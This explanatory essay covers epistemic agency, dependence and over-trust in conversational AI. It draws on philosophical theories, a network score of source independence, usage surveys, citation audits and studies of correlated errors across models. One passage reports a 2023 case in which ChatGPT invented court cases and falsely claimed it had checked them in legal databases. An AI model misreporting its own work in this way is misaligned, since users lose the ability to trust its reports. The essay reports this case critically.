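# Epistemic agency, epistemic vulnerability and over-trust in conversational AI

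## What are epistemic agency and over-trust?

A chatbot, or conversational AI, uses a large language model to answer people in ordinary dialogue. People have always learned most of what they know from others, but a chatbot selects the information, combines it and puts it into words before the user sees it. Philosophers ask how this affects *epistemic agency*, the control people have over how they form, check and revise their beliefs ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge). Psychologists and computer scientists mostly study a related problem, *over-trust*, in which users trust a source more than its reliability on the question justifies.

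Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks a chatbot whether she can also take ibuprofen for back pain. She should ask a doctor or pharmacist first, because taking the two together raises the risk of serious bleeding, but she does not know this. By the end of the conversation she will probably have formed a belief about whether ibuprofen is safe for her, and she will then decide whether to take it.

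### Control over one's own beliefs

Gunn and Lynch (2021), in *The Internet and Epistemic Agency*, define epistemic agency as a capacity to take responsibility for one's own states of mind and for what one contributes to the wider "epistemic environment". Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, derive a narrow and a broad sense from this definition. The woman exercises epistemic agency in the narrow sense when she stops to ask why she thinks ibuprofen is harmless and changes her mind, and in the broad sense when she affects what other people know or how they weigh evidence, for instance by posting the chatbot's answer in a forum for heart patients.

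Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, also apply the term to AI systems that pursue epistemic goals on their own and change what people know. They leave open whether such systems have beliefs to reflect on. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, focuses on people's agency. He is warier of applying the term to AI because some philosophers deny that AI has the understanding or intentions that agency may require.

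Whether people control their beliefs is an old dispute. Doxastic voluntarists hold that they do, at least sometimes. Opponents reply that belief rarely works that way. Once the woman has read the bleeding warning on the packet, she cannot decide to believe that the tablets are safe, however much her back hurts. But she did decide to read the packet. People choose whom to ask, whether to look further and when to stop, and those choices affect what they believe. Cardiff University's *Do we have the will to change what we believe?* (2019) takes its example from a tweet that advised people to unfollow models and influencers on Instagram and follow artists and designers instead. This indirect control is enough to make epistemic agency worth having, even if voluntarism is false.

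Coeckelbergh calls his position "medium voluntarist" because he thinks what people believe depends partly on what they want to believe and partly on their surroundings. He borrows a character called Claire, who grew up among racists, absorbed the belief that white people are superior, and later learns that science gives it no support. She can drop the belief, but her social media may be full of targeted propaganda, people who share the belief, and unexplained correlations between skin colour and success, which make keeping it less work than revising it. Claire is a thought experiment, and Coeckelbergh doesn't measure this effect. The same point about effort applies to chatbots. The woman with the bad back can still read the leaflet or ring an out-of-hours pharmacist, but once there is a clear answer on the screen, both feel like extra work.

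Using a chatbot can also increase epistemic agency. Gunn and Lynch conclude that some uses of the internet undermine epistemic agency in some respects and increase it in others. Without the chatbot, the woman might have had only a guess to go on that evening, and a good answer would tell her what to ask the pharmacist in the morning.

### Why nobody can check most of what they know

This does not mean that she ought to work the matter out for herself. Hardwig (1985) begins *Epistemic Dependence* with a list of things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, because there is too much evidence and much of it takes years of training to understand. Relying on other people for beliefs one cannot fully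 check is called *epistemic dependence*.

In Hardwig's defence of it, person A has evidence for some claim, *p*, and person B has none, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe *p*. Hardwig holds that B's belief in *p* is then rational, even if B could not do A's research, judge its quality or follow A's explanation of it. Suppose A is a pharmacist, B is the woman, and *p* is the claim that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin. She doesn't know how either drug acts on the blood, but she knows that pharmacists study such things for years, and on Hardwig's account that is enough to make her belief rational. Anyone who denies this has to accept the odd conclusion that people become less rational as their society learns more, because each of them holds a smaller part of the evidence.

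Hardwig adds that B's reasons are not evidence for *p* itself, because the case for *p* is no stronger after B finds out about A's evidence than it was before. He also argues that a chain of people vouching for one another has to end with somebody who has the evidence. Ben Almassi disputes the first claim in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, where B's good reason to think that A has good reasons counts as evidence too. Almassi seems right in the ordinary sense of "evidence", since a pharmacist's warning surely ought to make the woman more confident that the tablets are dangerous. Hardwig's point about the chain holds either way, because her reasons are worth something only if somebody further along has the evidence.

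Hardwig next concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself, a conclusion people resist. In a footnote, he writes that a patient whose doctors disagree should not diagnose himself, even after reading up a little. The patient can sensibly ask other doctors which of his doctors is best, but then he depends on more experts than before. Hardwig allows exceptions. A layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to laypeople than to fellow experts, who can detect a biased argument by testing it. If the experts disagree and ranking them doesn't settle the matter, the layperson should suspend judgment where possible. If nobody can tell who the experts are, it would not be rational to defer to anyone.

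Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, on an experiment too large for any single university to run. He observes that many authors on such a paper will not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. So either a person can know something vicariously, without having the evidence, or the group knows it and none of its members do.

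If Hardwig is right, epistemic agency has to include choosing whom to depend on and noticing when to stop, since it cannot mean doing without other people. He writes, "I can and do choose where to establish my intellectual autonomy." Depending on others also exposes people to being misled or kept ignorant, which philosophers call *epistemic vulnerability*.

Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot can take the pharmacist's place in the formula. Learning something because someone tells you it is so is called *testimony*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* describes a split over whether the term fits AI. Some philosophers think testimony is an act the speaker is responsible for, so they deny that a program's sentences qualify. Others accept AI testimony and want to extend the theory to cover it.

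### Trust and reliance

"Trust" and "reliance" mean nearly the same thing in everyday speech, but research on chatbots needs to keep them apart, because researchers can ask about trust in a questionnaire but can only see reliance in behaviour. *Trust* is an attitude. The woman trusts the chatbot if she is ready to accept what it tells her without checking. *Reliance* is acting on its answer, in her case by taking the tablets or leaving them. She may rely on the answer without much trust because the pain is bad and the pharmacy has closed. She may also trust it completely but not rely on it because she has no ibuprofen in the house.

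*Over-trust* and *over-reliance* differ in the same way. Over-trust is a mismatch between a person's attitude and the reliability of the source. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer, and researchers measure it as the share of wrong answers that people accept. One can happen without the other. A user may know that a chatbot gets 95 out of 100 questions about minor ailments right and decide that checking every answer is not worth the trouble. She will then accept the five wrong answers too, which counts as over-reliance even though her trust was reasonable. Another user, who believes the chatbot never makes mistakes, over-trusts it even on a day when all its answers are correct.

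The opposite failure, *under-reliance*, is rejecting a correct answer. A person who ignored everything a chatbot produced would never over-rely on it, but would also learn nothing from it.

The words "on the matter at hand" are important in the definition of over-trust because a chatbot's reliability can vary by topic. A chatbot might be excellent on warfarin and ibuprofen, which pharmacists and health services have written about extensively, and poor on a drug that came out last year. A user who has had twenty good answers about well-documented drugs has learned little about how reliable the chatbot is on new ones.

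### How a chatbot produces an answer

How much of an answer the woman can check depends partly on where it came from. A developer first trains a language model on an enormous quantity of text to predict how a text continues. The training adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts well. Marchal and colleagues use the term "parametric knowledge" for the information about the world that ends up in those numbers. A model that answers from its parameters alone generates the reply piece by piece without looking anything up, and it keeps no record linking a sentence about warfarin to the leaflets, textbooks and forum posts behind it.

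The developer then tunes the model. People write sample answers and rate the model's replies, and further training makes the kinds of replies they preferred more likely. Developers now also use other AI models as raters. Much of a chatbot's helpful manner comes from this stage. Most raters can tell whether a reply is clear and polite, but judging whether it is true may take an expert, such as a pharmacist for a question about medicines.

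The model usually receives other text along with the woman's question. The *operator*, the company that runs the service, can supply hidden instructions, often called a system prompt. A pharmacy chain might instruct the model to recommend the chain's own brand, or never to discuss doses. The service may also add notes from her earlier conversations. If it noted that she mentioned warfarin in March, the model may warn her about taking the two together when she asks only about ibuprofen. Without that note, she could get a good answer to the question she typed and still come to harm. Many chatbots also search the web, and the model then uses a few of the pages in its reply, usually with links.

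| What goes into the answer | Can the user see it? | Can the user change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | No, beyond what the developer publishes | No |
| Tuning on ratings | No, beyond a general description | Not for the answer in hand |
| Operator's instructions | Usually not, though some companies publish theirs | No, except by switching to another service |
| Web search | Partly: the links, but not the pages that the search passed over | Partly, by asking for a search or naming a source |
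| Memory of the user | Often the stored notes, rarely which of them affected an answer | Often, by deleting notes or turning memory off |
| The question itself | Yes | Yes |

The user's influence comes almost entirely at the end. She has real power to mention her other medicines, ask for sources and open them. But with a page of search results, she would have chosen which pages to read and combined the information herself, perhaps badly. The chatbot has already done this for her, and much of what shaped its choices is hidden from her.

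### How many people ask chatbots for information

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than 1 billion people use the company's chatbot, ChatGPT. Outside work, the largest category of messages is "asking", which OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) defines as seeking information or clarification, rather than requesting that the program produce something or just expressing a view or feeling. According to Search Engine Journal, a study of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 found that the share devoted to seeking information rose from 14% to 24% in a year.

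A company's records leave out people who don't use its products, so surveys are a useful check. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 American adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. About half used chatbots, roughly a quarter used them every day, and about four in ten used them to search for information. Three in ten thought chatbots helped keep them informed, and 5% thought the opposite. Guskin and Schreier (2026), in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, put the share of users at 49%, up from 33% in 2024, though some of the rise may come from a change in Pew's question.

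Far fewer people use chatbots for news and politics. In August 2026, 15% of American adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, while 65% never did (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). Only 8% had asked a chatbot about the 2026 elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). The Reuters Institute's survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets put weekly use of chatbots for news at 10%, up from 7%, according to a summary by the University of Oxford.

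Haner also found that 57% of the Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information there at least sometimes. Many of these people seem to rely on a source they do not fully trust. Others get answers from AI without opening a chatbot. Six in ten of the adults Gottfried and colleagues surveyed had read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, and another one in ten were not sure whether they had.

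## When does depending on others for information make someone vulnerable?

Someone who depends on others for information is epistemically vulnerable to the extent that somebody else controls what she can find out and she could not tell if something went wrong, even if nobody ever misleads her. Dependence alone cannot be what makes a chatbot user vulnerable, because everyone depends on other people for most of what they know. The woman with back pain depends on her pharmacist, but if the pharmacist gives her bad advice about ibuprofen, she can read the leaflet in the box, ask her doctor or try the pharmacy across the road. Without those options, she would depend on the pharmacist for the same answer but have no way to catch a mistake or a lie.

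People take precautions by checking information with independent sources. Cardiff University's *Depending on others for knowledge* (2020) gives the example of a lost traveller who wants to confirm a stranger's directions but does not ask the stranger's companion. A patient who wants a second opinion on a serious diagnosis goes to another practice, because doctors in the same clinic talk to each other.

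A journal issue described by PERITIA, a research project on trust in experts, includes two philosophical accounts of epistemic vulnerability. The issue's editors write that "in trusting someone you put yourself in their power to some extent". Casey Johnson writes about what people owe to those who depend on them for knowledge, and Emily Sullivan and six co-authors write about how a person's sources connect to one another.

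### Obligations nobody agreed to

People often explain obligations by pointing to a promise or a contract. The care ethicist Kittay calls this the voluntarism model (unrelated to voluntarism about belief). It doesn't easily explain what adults owe a newborn, who has made no agreement with anyone. On Kittay's vulnerability model, we can owe someone care because they need it and depend on us for it.

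Johnson applied the vulnerability model to knowledge in 2020. One case is based on a real schoolteacher who withdrew from his teaching after students attacked him. He knew he was failing his classes but stayed because his pension was close and he had summers free. On the vulnerability model, he wronged his pupils because they needed to learn and relied on him, whatever his contract required. Johnson adds that a teacher could fail pupils this way without meaning to.

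Dalmiya (2024), in *Epistemic Normativity in Non-Ideal Worlds*, reads Johnson's "care-based epistemology" as changing the purpose of the rules of good thinking. On this reading, the rules should help build healthy communities that meet their members' needs for knowledge. Dalmiya is sympathetic, but thinks Johnson ignores or rejects two theoretical resources that would strengthen the case.

Johnson's account applies fairly easily to chatbot companies. On the voluntarism model, a developer owes the woman whatever it promises in its terms of service, which may be very little. On the vulnerability model, it owes her more, because it knows that people ask its chatbot medical questions and that many of them cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. It is harder to say how much more, or who owes it. The schoolteacher knew which pupils were his, but with a chatbot, one company trains the model, another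 may write the hidden instructions, and a stranger wrote the web page the answer draws on.

An obligation doesn't protect anyone if the people who have it ignore it. The woman's vulnerability also depends on who else she can get information from.

### Eva and the people who repeat Luke

Sullivan, Sondag and colleagues (2020), in *Vulnerability in Social Epistemic Networks*, describe a woman called Eva, who starts out alone in a garden and knows only what she can see and work out for herself. She finds an informant, Steve, but he has seen little that she hasn't. So she also asks her neighbours Theresa, Ursula and Vera, and when her informants disagree she goes with the majority, which in practice means ignoring Steve. Then she overhears the three neighbours talking to a man called Luke and realises that much of what they have told her came from him. She thought she had four sources, but in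 a sense she had two. Sullivan and colleagues write that by neglecting this, she had made Luke her "epistemic dictator".

Eva keeps talking to all of them, but now counts the three neighbours as one source. She considers whether Steve or Luke knows more about the topic, and whether the neighbours' belief in Luke is a reason to trust him. She also finds two new informants who, as far as she can tell, don't talk to any of the others.

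She couldn't do any of this until she overheard that conversation. Chatbot users rarely get the same chance, because they see only the answers and, at best, some links.

### Scoring a network of sources

To measure Eva's position, Sullivan and colleagues draw a network with an arrow from each person to everyone that person tells things to. Write δ(a, b) for the number of arrows on the shortest route from a to b. Two of Eva's sources, x and y, are *m-independent* with respect to her if, with Eva herself left out of the network, there is nobody, s, for whom

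δ(s, x) + δ(s, y) ≤ m

Two people x and y are m-independent when nobody is close enough to both of them to be the origin of what they both say. The person s can also be x or y, at a distance of 0 from themselves. If Theresa got her news straight from Ursula, Ursula's distances to herself and to Theresa would add up to 0 + 1 = 1, so the two would not be 1-independent. In the story, Luke is one arrow from each of them, so the sum is 2, and Theresa and Ursula are 1-independent but not 2-independent. Nobody informs both Steve and Theresa, so they are m-independent for every m.

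Eva is an *(m,k)-observer* if she hears from k different sources and every pair of them is m-independent. She can be an (m,k)-observer for several pairs of numbers at once, so her score is the best product she can get:

S = max(m × k), for m from 1 to 5 and k from 2 to 5

A person with one source scores 1, and a person with none scores 0. Sullivan and colleagues cap m at 5 because people in most real social networks are at most about six steps apart.

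If Eva counts all four informants, they are only 1-independent, so she gets 1 × 4 = 4. If she counts only Steve and one of the neighbours, she gets 5 × 2 = 10. Her score is 10, the same as if she had only two informants. This calculation also applies to chatbots.

| Who the person hears from | Best m × k | Score S |
|---|---|---|
| Four fully independent sources | 5 × 4 | 20 |
| Eva's network: Steve, and three people repeating Luke | 5 × 2 | 10 |
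| One source | (fixed by rule) | 1 |
| Three chatbots repeating one article | 1 × 3 | 3 |
| One chatbot and one fully independent source | 5 × 2 | 10 |

Suppose the woman has asked three chatbots about ibuprofen and all three relied on the same article. Asking a fourth chatbot that uses the article would raise her score from 3 to 4. Calling the pharmacist would raise it to 10, as long as the pharmacist isn't also relying on that article.

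Sullivan and colleagues then multiply S by D, the number of different viewpoints the sources pass on. They also measure how fragile a position is by how far it could fall if somebody added or removed a few arrows. Eva's position is fragile because her S would drop from 10 to 3 if Steve stopped speaking to her. If a person relies on one chatbot, her S can only drop from 1 to 0, and it could rise to 10 if she added one good source.

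Sullivan and colleagues tested part of this on real people, using 60,230 tweets about vaccine safety from a week in March 2017. They removed accounts with few connections to the discussion, which left 185, and treated a retweet as proof that one account had heard from another. Only 28 of the 185 (15%) did at least as well as someone with three 3-independent sources and two viewpoints, and 64 scored zero. The researchers acknowledge that people read plenty of things they don't retweet, so these numbers probably make people look worse off than they were. An account that retweets nobody also scores zero, and that could include a health agency that only posts its own advice.

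### What the score misses

The score does not measure how reliable the sources are. A single pharmacist scores 1, while five strangers at a bus stop who have never met and know nothing about drugs score 25. Sullivan and colleagues deliberately leave out reliability because other philosophers have covered it well, but anyone using the score to decide whom to ask would have to consider reliability too.

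A longer chain of copying also inflates the score. Suppose each of the three chatbots relies on a different news site, and all three sites copied one press release. The press release is two arrows from each chatbot, so the sum for any pair is 4 and every pair is 3-independent. S therefore rises from 3 to 9, even though the woman who reads the three answers has learned nothing extra.

A chatbot can also blend several sources into a single answer. If she had read eight unrelated web pages herself, she would have scored the maximum of 25. If a chatbot reads the same pages and writes her a paragraph, she has one source and scores 1, although all eight may have affected what she reads. The number of viewpoints, D, partly makes up for this, because a chatbot that explains both sides of a dispute passes on two. But neither number reflects a page that the chatbot read and left out.

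### What a chatbot user gives up

A chatbot user may lose, to different degrees, the ability to choose her sources, see where a claim came from, compare different versions of it, notice when the source changes, and stop using the chatbot.

The service, more than the user, determines which sources the user sees. *User First Intelligence* (2026) summarises an audit of 55,393 searches, in which nearly 30% of the websites cited in Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) were missing from the first page of results. Another audit, of 11,500 searches, found little overlap between the sources that Google Search, AI Overviews and Google's chatbot Gemini retrieved. A user who switches from one to another may therefore get different evidence without having asked for it.

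AI wrote some of that evidence. *User First Intelligence* also covers an audit of four chatbots in which detection software classed about 16% of the sources they cited as AI-generated. The figure is rough because such software makes mistakes. Marchal and colleagues worry that one AI system may report something and others may repeat it, making the original evidence harder to find.

Links help users see where a claim came from, but they cover only part of an answer. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), passages with a citation made up a median of 39% of the text in 274 of Gemini's responses to shopping questions. The rest may also have had good support, but readers couldn't tell from the links. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) covers 3,481 medical questions for which Google showed an AI Overview. Most of the Overviews cited several sources, but 327 cited none, and this happened more often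 as the questions became longer, more complex and riskier, which is when a patient would most want a source.

Few people open the links in AI search summaries. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, followed the browsing of 900 American adults for the Pew Research Center in March 2025. On pages with an AI Overview, people clicked on one of its sources in about 1% of visits. The true figure may be a little higher, because the study counted only the first three sources in each Overview. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. This difference persisted after controlling for the length and wording of the searches, but Chapekis and colleagues say their data cannot show whether the Overviews caused it. Google called the methodology flawed and the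 searches unrepresentative, according to The Deep Dive (2025).

An experiment gives better evidence about the cause. For *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) had more than 1,000 people in the United States install a browser extension that hid the Overviews from a randomly chosen group for two weeks. They report in ProMarket that when an Overview appeared, clicks on unpaid links to other websites fell by 39.8% and searches without any click rose by 34.5%. These figures cover all the unpaid links on the page, not just the ones the Overview cited.

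Not clicking can be sensible if the summary has answered the question. The Indian School of Business's *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic* attributes the drop in clicks to users being content with Google's answers. But MediaCat's *Study: Google AI Overviews slash clicks by 40%* reports that the experiment found no improvement in users' experience, so contentment can't be the whole explanation. People who choose to open a chatbot may also behave differently from people who find a summary above their search results. On this difference, MediaCat reports only the researchers' suggestion that Google's chat-style AI Mode may reduce traffic to other sites even more.

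Changes in a chatbot's answers are hard to notice. A nurse can compare last year's drug handbook with this year's, but a chatbot user has no earlier edition to check unless she saved her old conversations. Even those may not help much, because *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* reports that the sources shown with a product recommendation changed between repeated requests. Cardiff University describes a "star network", in which many people depend on one source and don't exchange information with each other. If that source gets worse, "You might not even notice something has changed." More than a billion people using one chatbot are somewhat like a star network, but they can still compare answers, as some do by posting screenshots of bad ones.

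Leaving is easier, at least for someone who has chosen to use a chatbot. The woman can switch to a competitor in a minute, though she will have to tell the new chatbot that she takes warfarin. A summary inside a search engine she already uses is harder to avoid, and Agarwal and Sen had to build software to remove it. Switching, like comparing, protects her only if the next chatbot doesn't make the same mistakes.

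### Do different chatbots make the same mistakes?

They often do, partly because they can share a source, as Eva's neighbours did. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) describes "bixonimania", an apparently invented disease that first appeared in preprints (papers posted before peer review) under the name of a researcher who did not exist. Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and ChatGPT all repeated it, and so did human researchers who relied on AI output. A user who asked all four chatbots would have had four sources and a score of 4.

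Models also share errors that nobody can trace to a single document. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another set of questions, mostly with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models chose the same wrong option in 42% of the cases where both were wrong, compared with about 13% by chance.

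Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even across companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of the pattern, since good models would agree on a correct answer that the key marked wrong. Such mistakes would not explain why agreement was so common in general, and Kim and colleagues also found shared errors when models rated job applicants.

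More recent tests suggest the same thing. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, fewer than the best single model (90.5%). On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority often outvoted it, much as Eva's neighbours outvoted Steve.

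The problem goes beyond multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by three older models (GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini) on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they always erred together, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models used 100 excerpts from tutoring sessions to diagnose why school pupils were struggling with maths. The models agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with the human experts. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) adds that a model can also mislead by repeating the same answer, so asking the same chatbot the same question again is a weak check.

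There is also evidence that models differ in useful ways. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) covers 67 leading models and finds almost no multiple-choice questions that all of them got wrong. It does find some open-ended problems in maths, code and science that every model got wrong. So at least one chatbot often has the right answer, but the user has to know which one to believe.

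Asking a second chatbot still helps. Suppose two chatbots each get 90% of four-option questions right and their errors are unrelated. If they agree, the chance that both are wrong is about 0.4%. Now suppose that half the questions one gets wrong are also ones the other gets wrong, and that when both are wrong they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The chance that an agreed answer is wrong rises to about 3.4%. That is lower than the 10% risk of asking only one, but more than eight times the risk a user would expect if she assumed their errors were unrelated. The "half" is an assumption made for this example, and the real share will vary with the topic.

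### Three ways AI can keep a false belief in place

Coeckelbergh describes three ways AI can make a belief harder to revise, using the example of Claire, a character who is trying to give up a racist belief. He is thinking mainly of social media, and the three ways don't all apply equally well to chatbots.

*Manipulation* happens when somebody deliberately uses AI to influence what others believe, as with the propaganda aimed at Claire. An operator or advertiser who can shape a chatbot's answers can influence its users in this way.

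*Epistemic bubbles* can form without anyone intending harm. Coeckelbergh takes the term from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who distinguishes a bubble, where other voices are missing, from an echo chamber, where members have learned to distrust outsiders. People in a bubble have less reason to question what they believe.

The best evidence here suggests that AI search can counteract filter bubbles. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses an experiment at The Washington Post in autumn 2024. The newspaper put an AI answer with up to five cited articles above the search results of 10,922 readers, and gave 26,639 others the ordinary results from the same collection. The AI answers made readers' collective attention more diverse and gave them more information in common. But those answers drew on one newspaper's articles. A chatbot that remembers its user, or tends to agree with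 her, could still put her in a bubble. Marchal and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, a "monoculture" in which everybody gets information framed and weighed in the same way. People would then agree with each other more, and errors shared by the models would matter more too.

The last route is *statistical information as the default*, like the unexplained correlations that Claire sees. This seems the weakest of the three for chatbots. If Claire asks a chatbot about such a correlation, it can tell her about discrimination and inherited wealth, the causal knowledge Coeckelbergh fears will go missing. A related problem does apply, because models learn from what people have written, so a popular mistake can become the default answer. In the Colombian law test, many models chose the same tempting wrong option.

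Coeckelbergh also compares this to a nudge, such as a supermarket putting organic food where shoppers will see it first, though they can still buy the other products. AI Overviews are a close match, because in Agarwal and Sen's experiment every link was still on the page but people used them far less.

### When giving up control is worth it

Eva was safest from liars when she was alone in her garden, but she knew almost nothing. She was right to go looking for Steve, even though depending on him meant giving up some control, and anyone who treats a loss of control as a loss of knowledge has to explain why. The woman with back pain is in a similar position if her only alternative to the chatbot is a guess, though whether she should believe the chatbot is a separate question.

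Some evidence suggests that AI can choose better sources than a standard web search. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examines 7,583 Overviews with 61,212 references and reports that the websites they cited were more credible than the first-page results shown beside them. However, an Overview can still misreport a credible website. The four most cited websites were YouTube, Wikipedia, Facebook and Instagram, which is less reassuring than the overall comparison.

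A reply from Cardiff University to the argument from better information draws on Kant's defence of political rights. People without rights may live well under a kind ruler, but their well-being depends on luck, because the ruler may change. A person with one excellent source is in the same position, because she has true beliefs today but no protection if the source gets worse.

This is a good reason to want a second source while keeping the first. *Vulnerability, insecurity and the pathologies of trust and distrust* notes that trust can reduce vulnerability as well as deepen it. In Sullivan and colleagues' model, cutting off a source never improves anyone's position, and the only exception they allow is for a highly unreliable source.

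## When is it reasonable to believe a chatbot?

Philosophers disagree about whether reliability is enough to justify believing a chatbot. Some think people can reasonably believe what a chatbot says about a subject if it is usually right about it. Others think a chatbot's answer is never a good reason for belief by itself, because a chatbot does not understand what it writes and nobody can hold it to account. On the first view, the woman who takes warfarin needs to know how often the chatbot gets questions about drug interactions wrong. On the second, she would not be entitled to believe its answer about ibuprofen until she had confirmed it somewhere else, even if the chatbot's record were excellent.

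### Is a chatbot more like a witness or a fuel gauge?

There are well-developed theories of how people learn from instruments and of how they learn from each other. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, argues that neither kind fits chatbots.

The petrol in a car's tank moves the needle of the fuel gauge, and theories of instruments try to explain what entitles a driver to rely on the reading. The philosopher Ernest Sosa argues that her entitlement grows with use, because each correct reading gives her more reason to think the gauge reliable. Freiman objects that such theories assess the instrument and the eyesight of the person reading it, and have little to offer about sentences. Unlike the green light on a phone charger, which has no wording to examine, a chatbot's paragraph about ibuprofen may contain six claims, some true and some false, and nothing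 in the world determines those words in the way that petrol moves a needle.

*AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) finds that theories of testimony, though they deal with sentences, assume a human speaker. The speaker must intend to tell the listener something and be answerable for getting it wrong. When a computer produces a false result, people blame the programmer or their own use of it. The listener must also be able to trust the speaker, which takes more than being ready to accept an answer without checking. Annette Baier, a philosopher of trust, held that this kind of trust can be betrayed, whereas a machine can only disappoint. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker calls recorded railway station announcements "fake testimony".

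Freiman agrees that chatbots have no intentions. But people form beliefs from what chatbots tell them, so Freiman proposes a separate category, *AI-testimony*, with three conditions. The output must state a claim, or at least let the user infer one. AI must generate it and an algorithm must deliver it, with no other person directly involved. And the user must experience it much as she would the same message from a person, though this condition can be met to varying degrees. A defibrillator's instructions on where to put the pads do not qualify, because somebody recorded them in advance. A text from the user's brother that her phone reads aloud does not qualify either, because it is the brother's own testimony. But when a virtual assistant took the number of covid vaccinations from a World Health Organization dashboard and put it into a sentence, that sentence did qualify.

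Freiman's definition of knowledge from AI-testimony adds only that the claim must be true, so it counts lucky guesses as knowledge. If a chatbot made up an answer about ibuprofen and happened to be right, the woman would gain knowledge on this definition, even though a coin toss would have been about as reliable. The new category describes the kind of source she is using, but she still needs a way to judge when to believe it.

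*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and colleagues, 2025) argues that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. On this view, the woman could believe a chatbot that her hospital vouches for, but not one whose developer disclaims all medical use. Responsibility is useful to her because a hospital that has to answer for mistakes has a reason to prevent them, and because she would have somebody to complain to. But a company could accept full responsibility for a poor chatbot and regularly pay compensation for its mistakes, and a disclaimer doesn't make a chatbot's answers less accurate. Responsibility therefore seems to work better as evidence of reliability than as a replacement for it.

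### Five ways of judging a source

In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) considers five methods people already use to decide whether to believe something online, and argues that chatbots make all of them less effective to some degree. The examples date from 2023, and some apply better than others to current chatbots.

People often judge a source first by its *authority*, meaning whether it is established. Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot be an authority because it has a model of how people write but none of the world they write about. A chatbot that has learned chess from everything people have written about it might play decently for a while, then make an illegal move or start telling an anecdote about Bobby Fischer. There is some evidence against this view. Researchers who trained a language model only on records of the board game Othello found that it had developed an internal representation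 of the board. Magnus replies that a chatbot's training text also covers Shakespeare's *Othello* and much else, so any model of the game is only part of its model of language.

Even if a chatbot has no model of the world, that is a weak reason to disbelieve it. Someone who wants a good move from a game-playing model doesn't need to know what surrounds its internal board if the moves are good. A printed drug handbook has no model of the world either, and pharmacists treat it as an authority because of the people who compile it and its record of being right.

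Magnus's legal example is more worrying. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it could not do. Many chatbots can now search, so the same reply might be true today, but a user still has to look for signs that the search took place.

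*Style* is normally some evidence of knowledge, because people who learn to write like a physicist usually learn some physics too. It is much weaker evidence when the writer is a language model, which can learn the style without the physics. *Plausibility* is more useful for rejecting an answer than for accepting one. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis", it attributed the idea to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader can reject that without knowing any philosophy, because Popper and Lewis are not in the thesis's name. A plausible answer could still be a guess, and ChatGPT wrote guesses and facts in the same way, whereas a person would usually make clear that they were guessing.

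People who know part of a subject can also test a source on that part. Magnus calls this *calibration*, although the word more often means the match between confidence and accuracy. The method works with ordinary sources because it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ended exactly where the questioner's did. It can fail with chatbots. When Magnus asked ChatGPT directly about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, it answered that it had no information, which was sensible because only a handful of papers use the name. When Magnus first asked about a well-known related argument, ChatGPT explained that argument quite well, then produced several paragraphs about the thesis that were often terrible. A user who had tested it on the related argument would have begun to trust it just when it began inventing claims about the thesis.

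The remaining method is *sampling*, or comparing several sources. Agreement between two chatbots lowers the risk of error even when they share many of their mistakes, so Magnus is too pessimistic in thinking that asking several is little better than asking one. Magnus also asks why anyone who plans to consult traditional sources would bother with a chatbot. One reason is that the chatbot can tell them what to look for. Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, argues that people can learn from a source with no concern for the truth when they can confirm its claims themselves. ("Bullshit" is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without that concern.) The woman might never have thought to check whether ibuprofen interacts with warfarin, but once the chatbot has mentioned it, she can find the warning in the leaflet within a minute.

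### Can a true answer still be unjustified?

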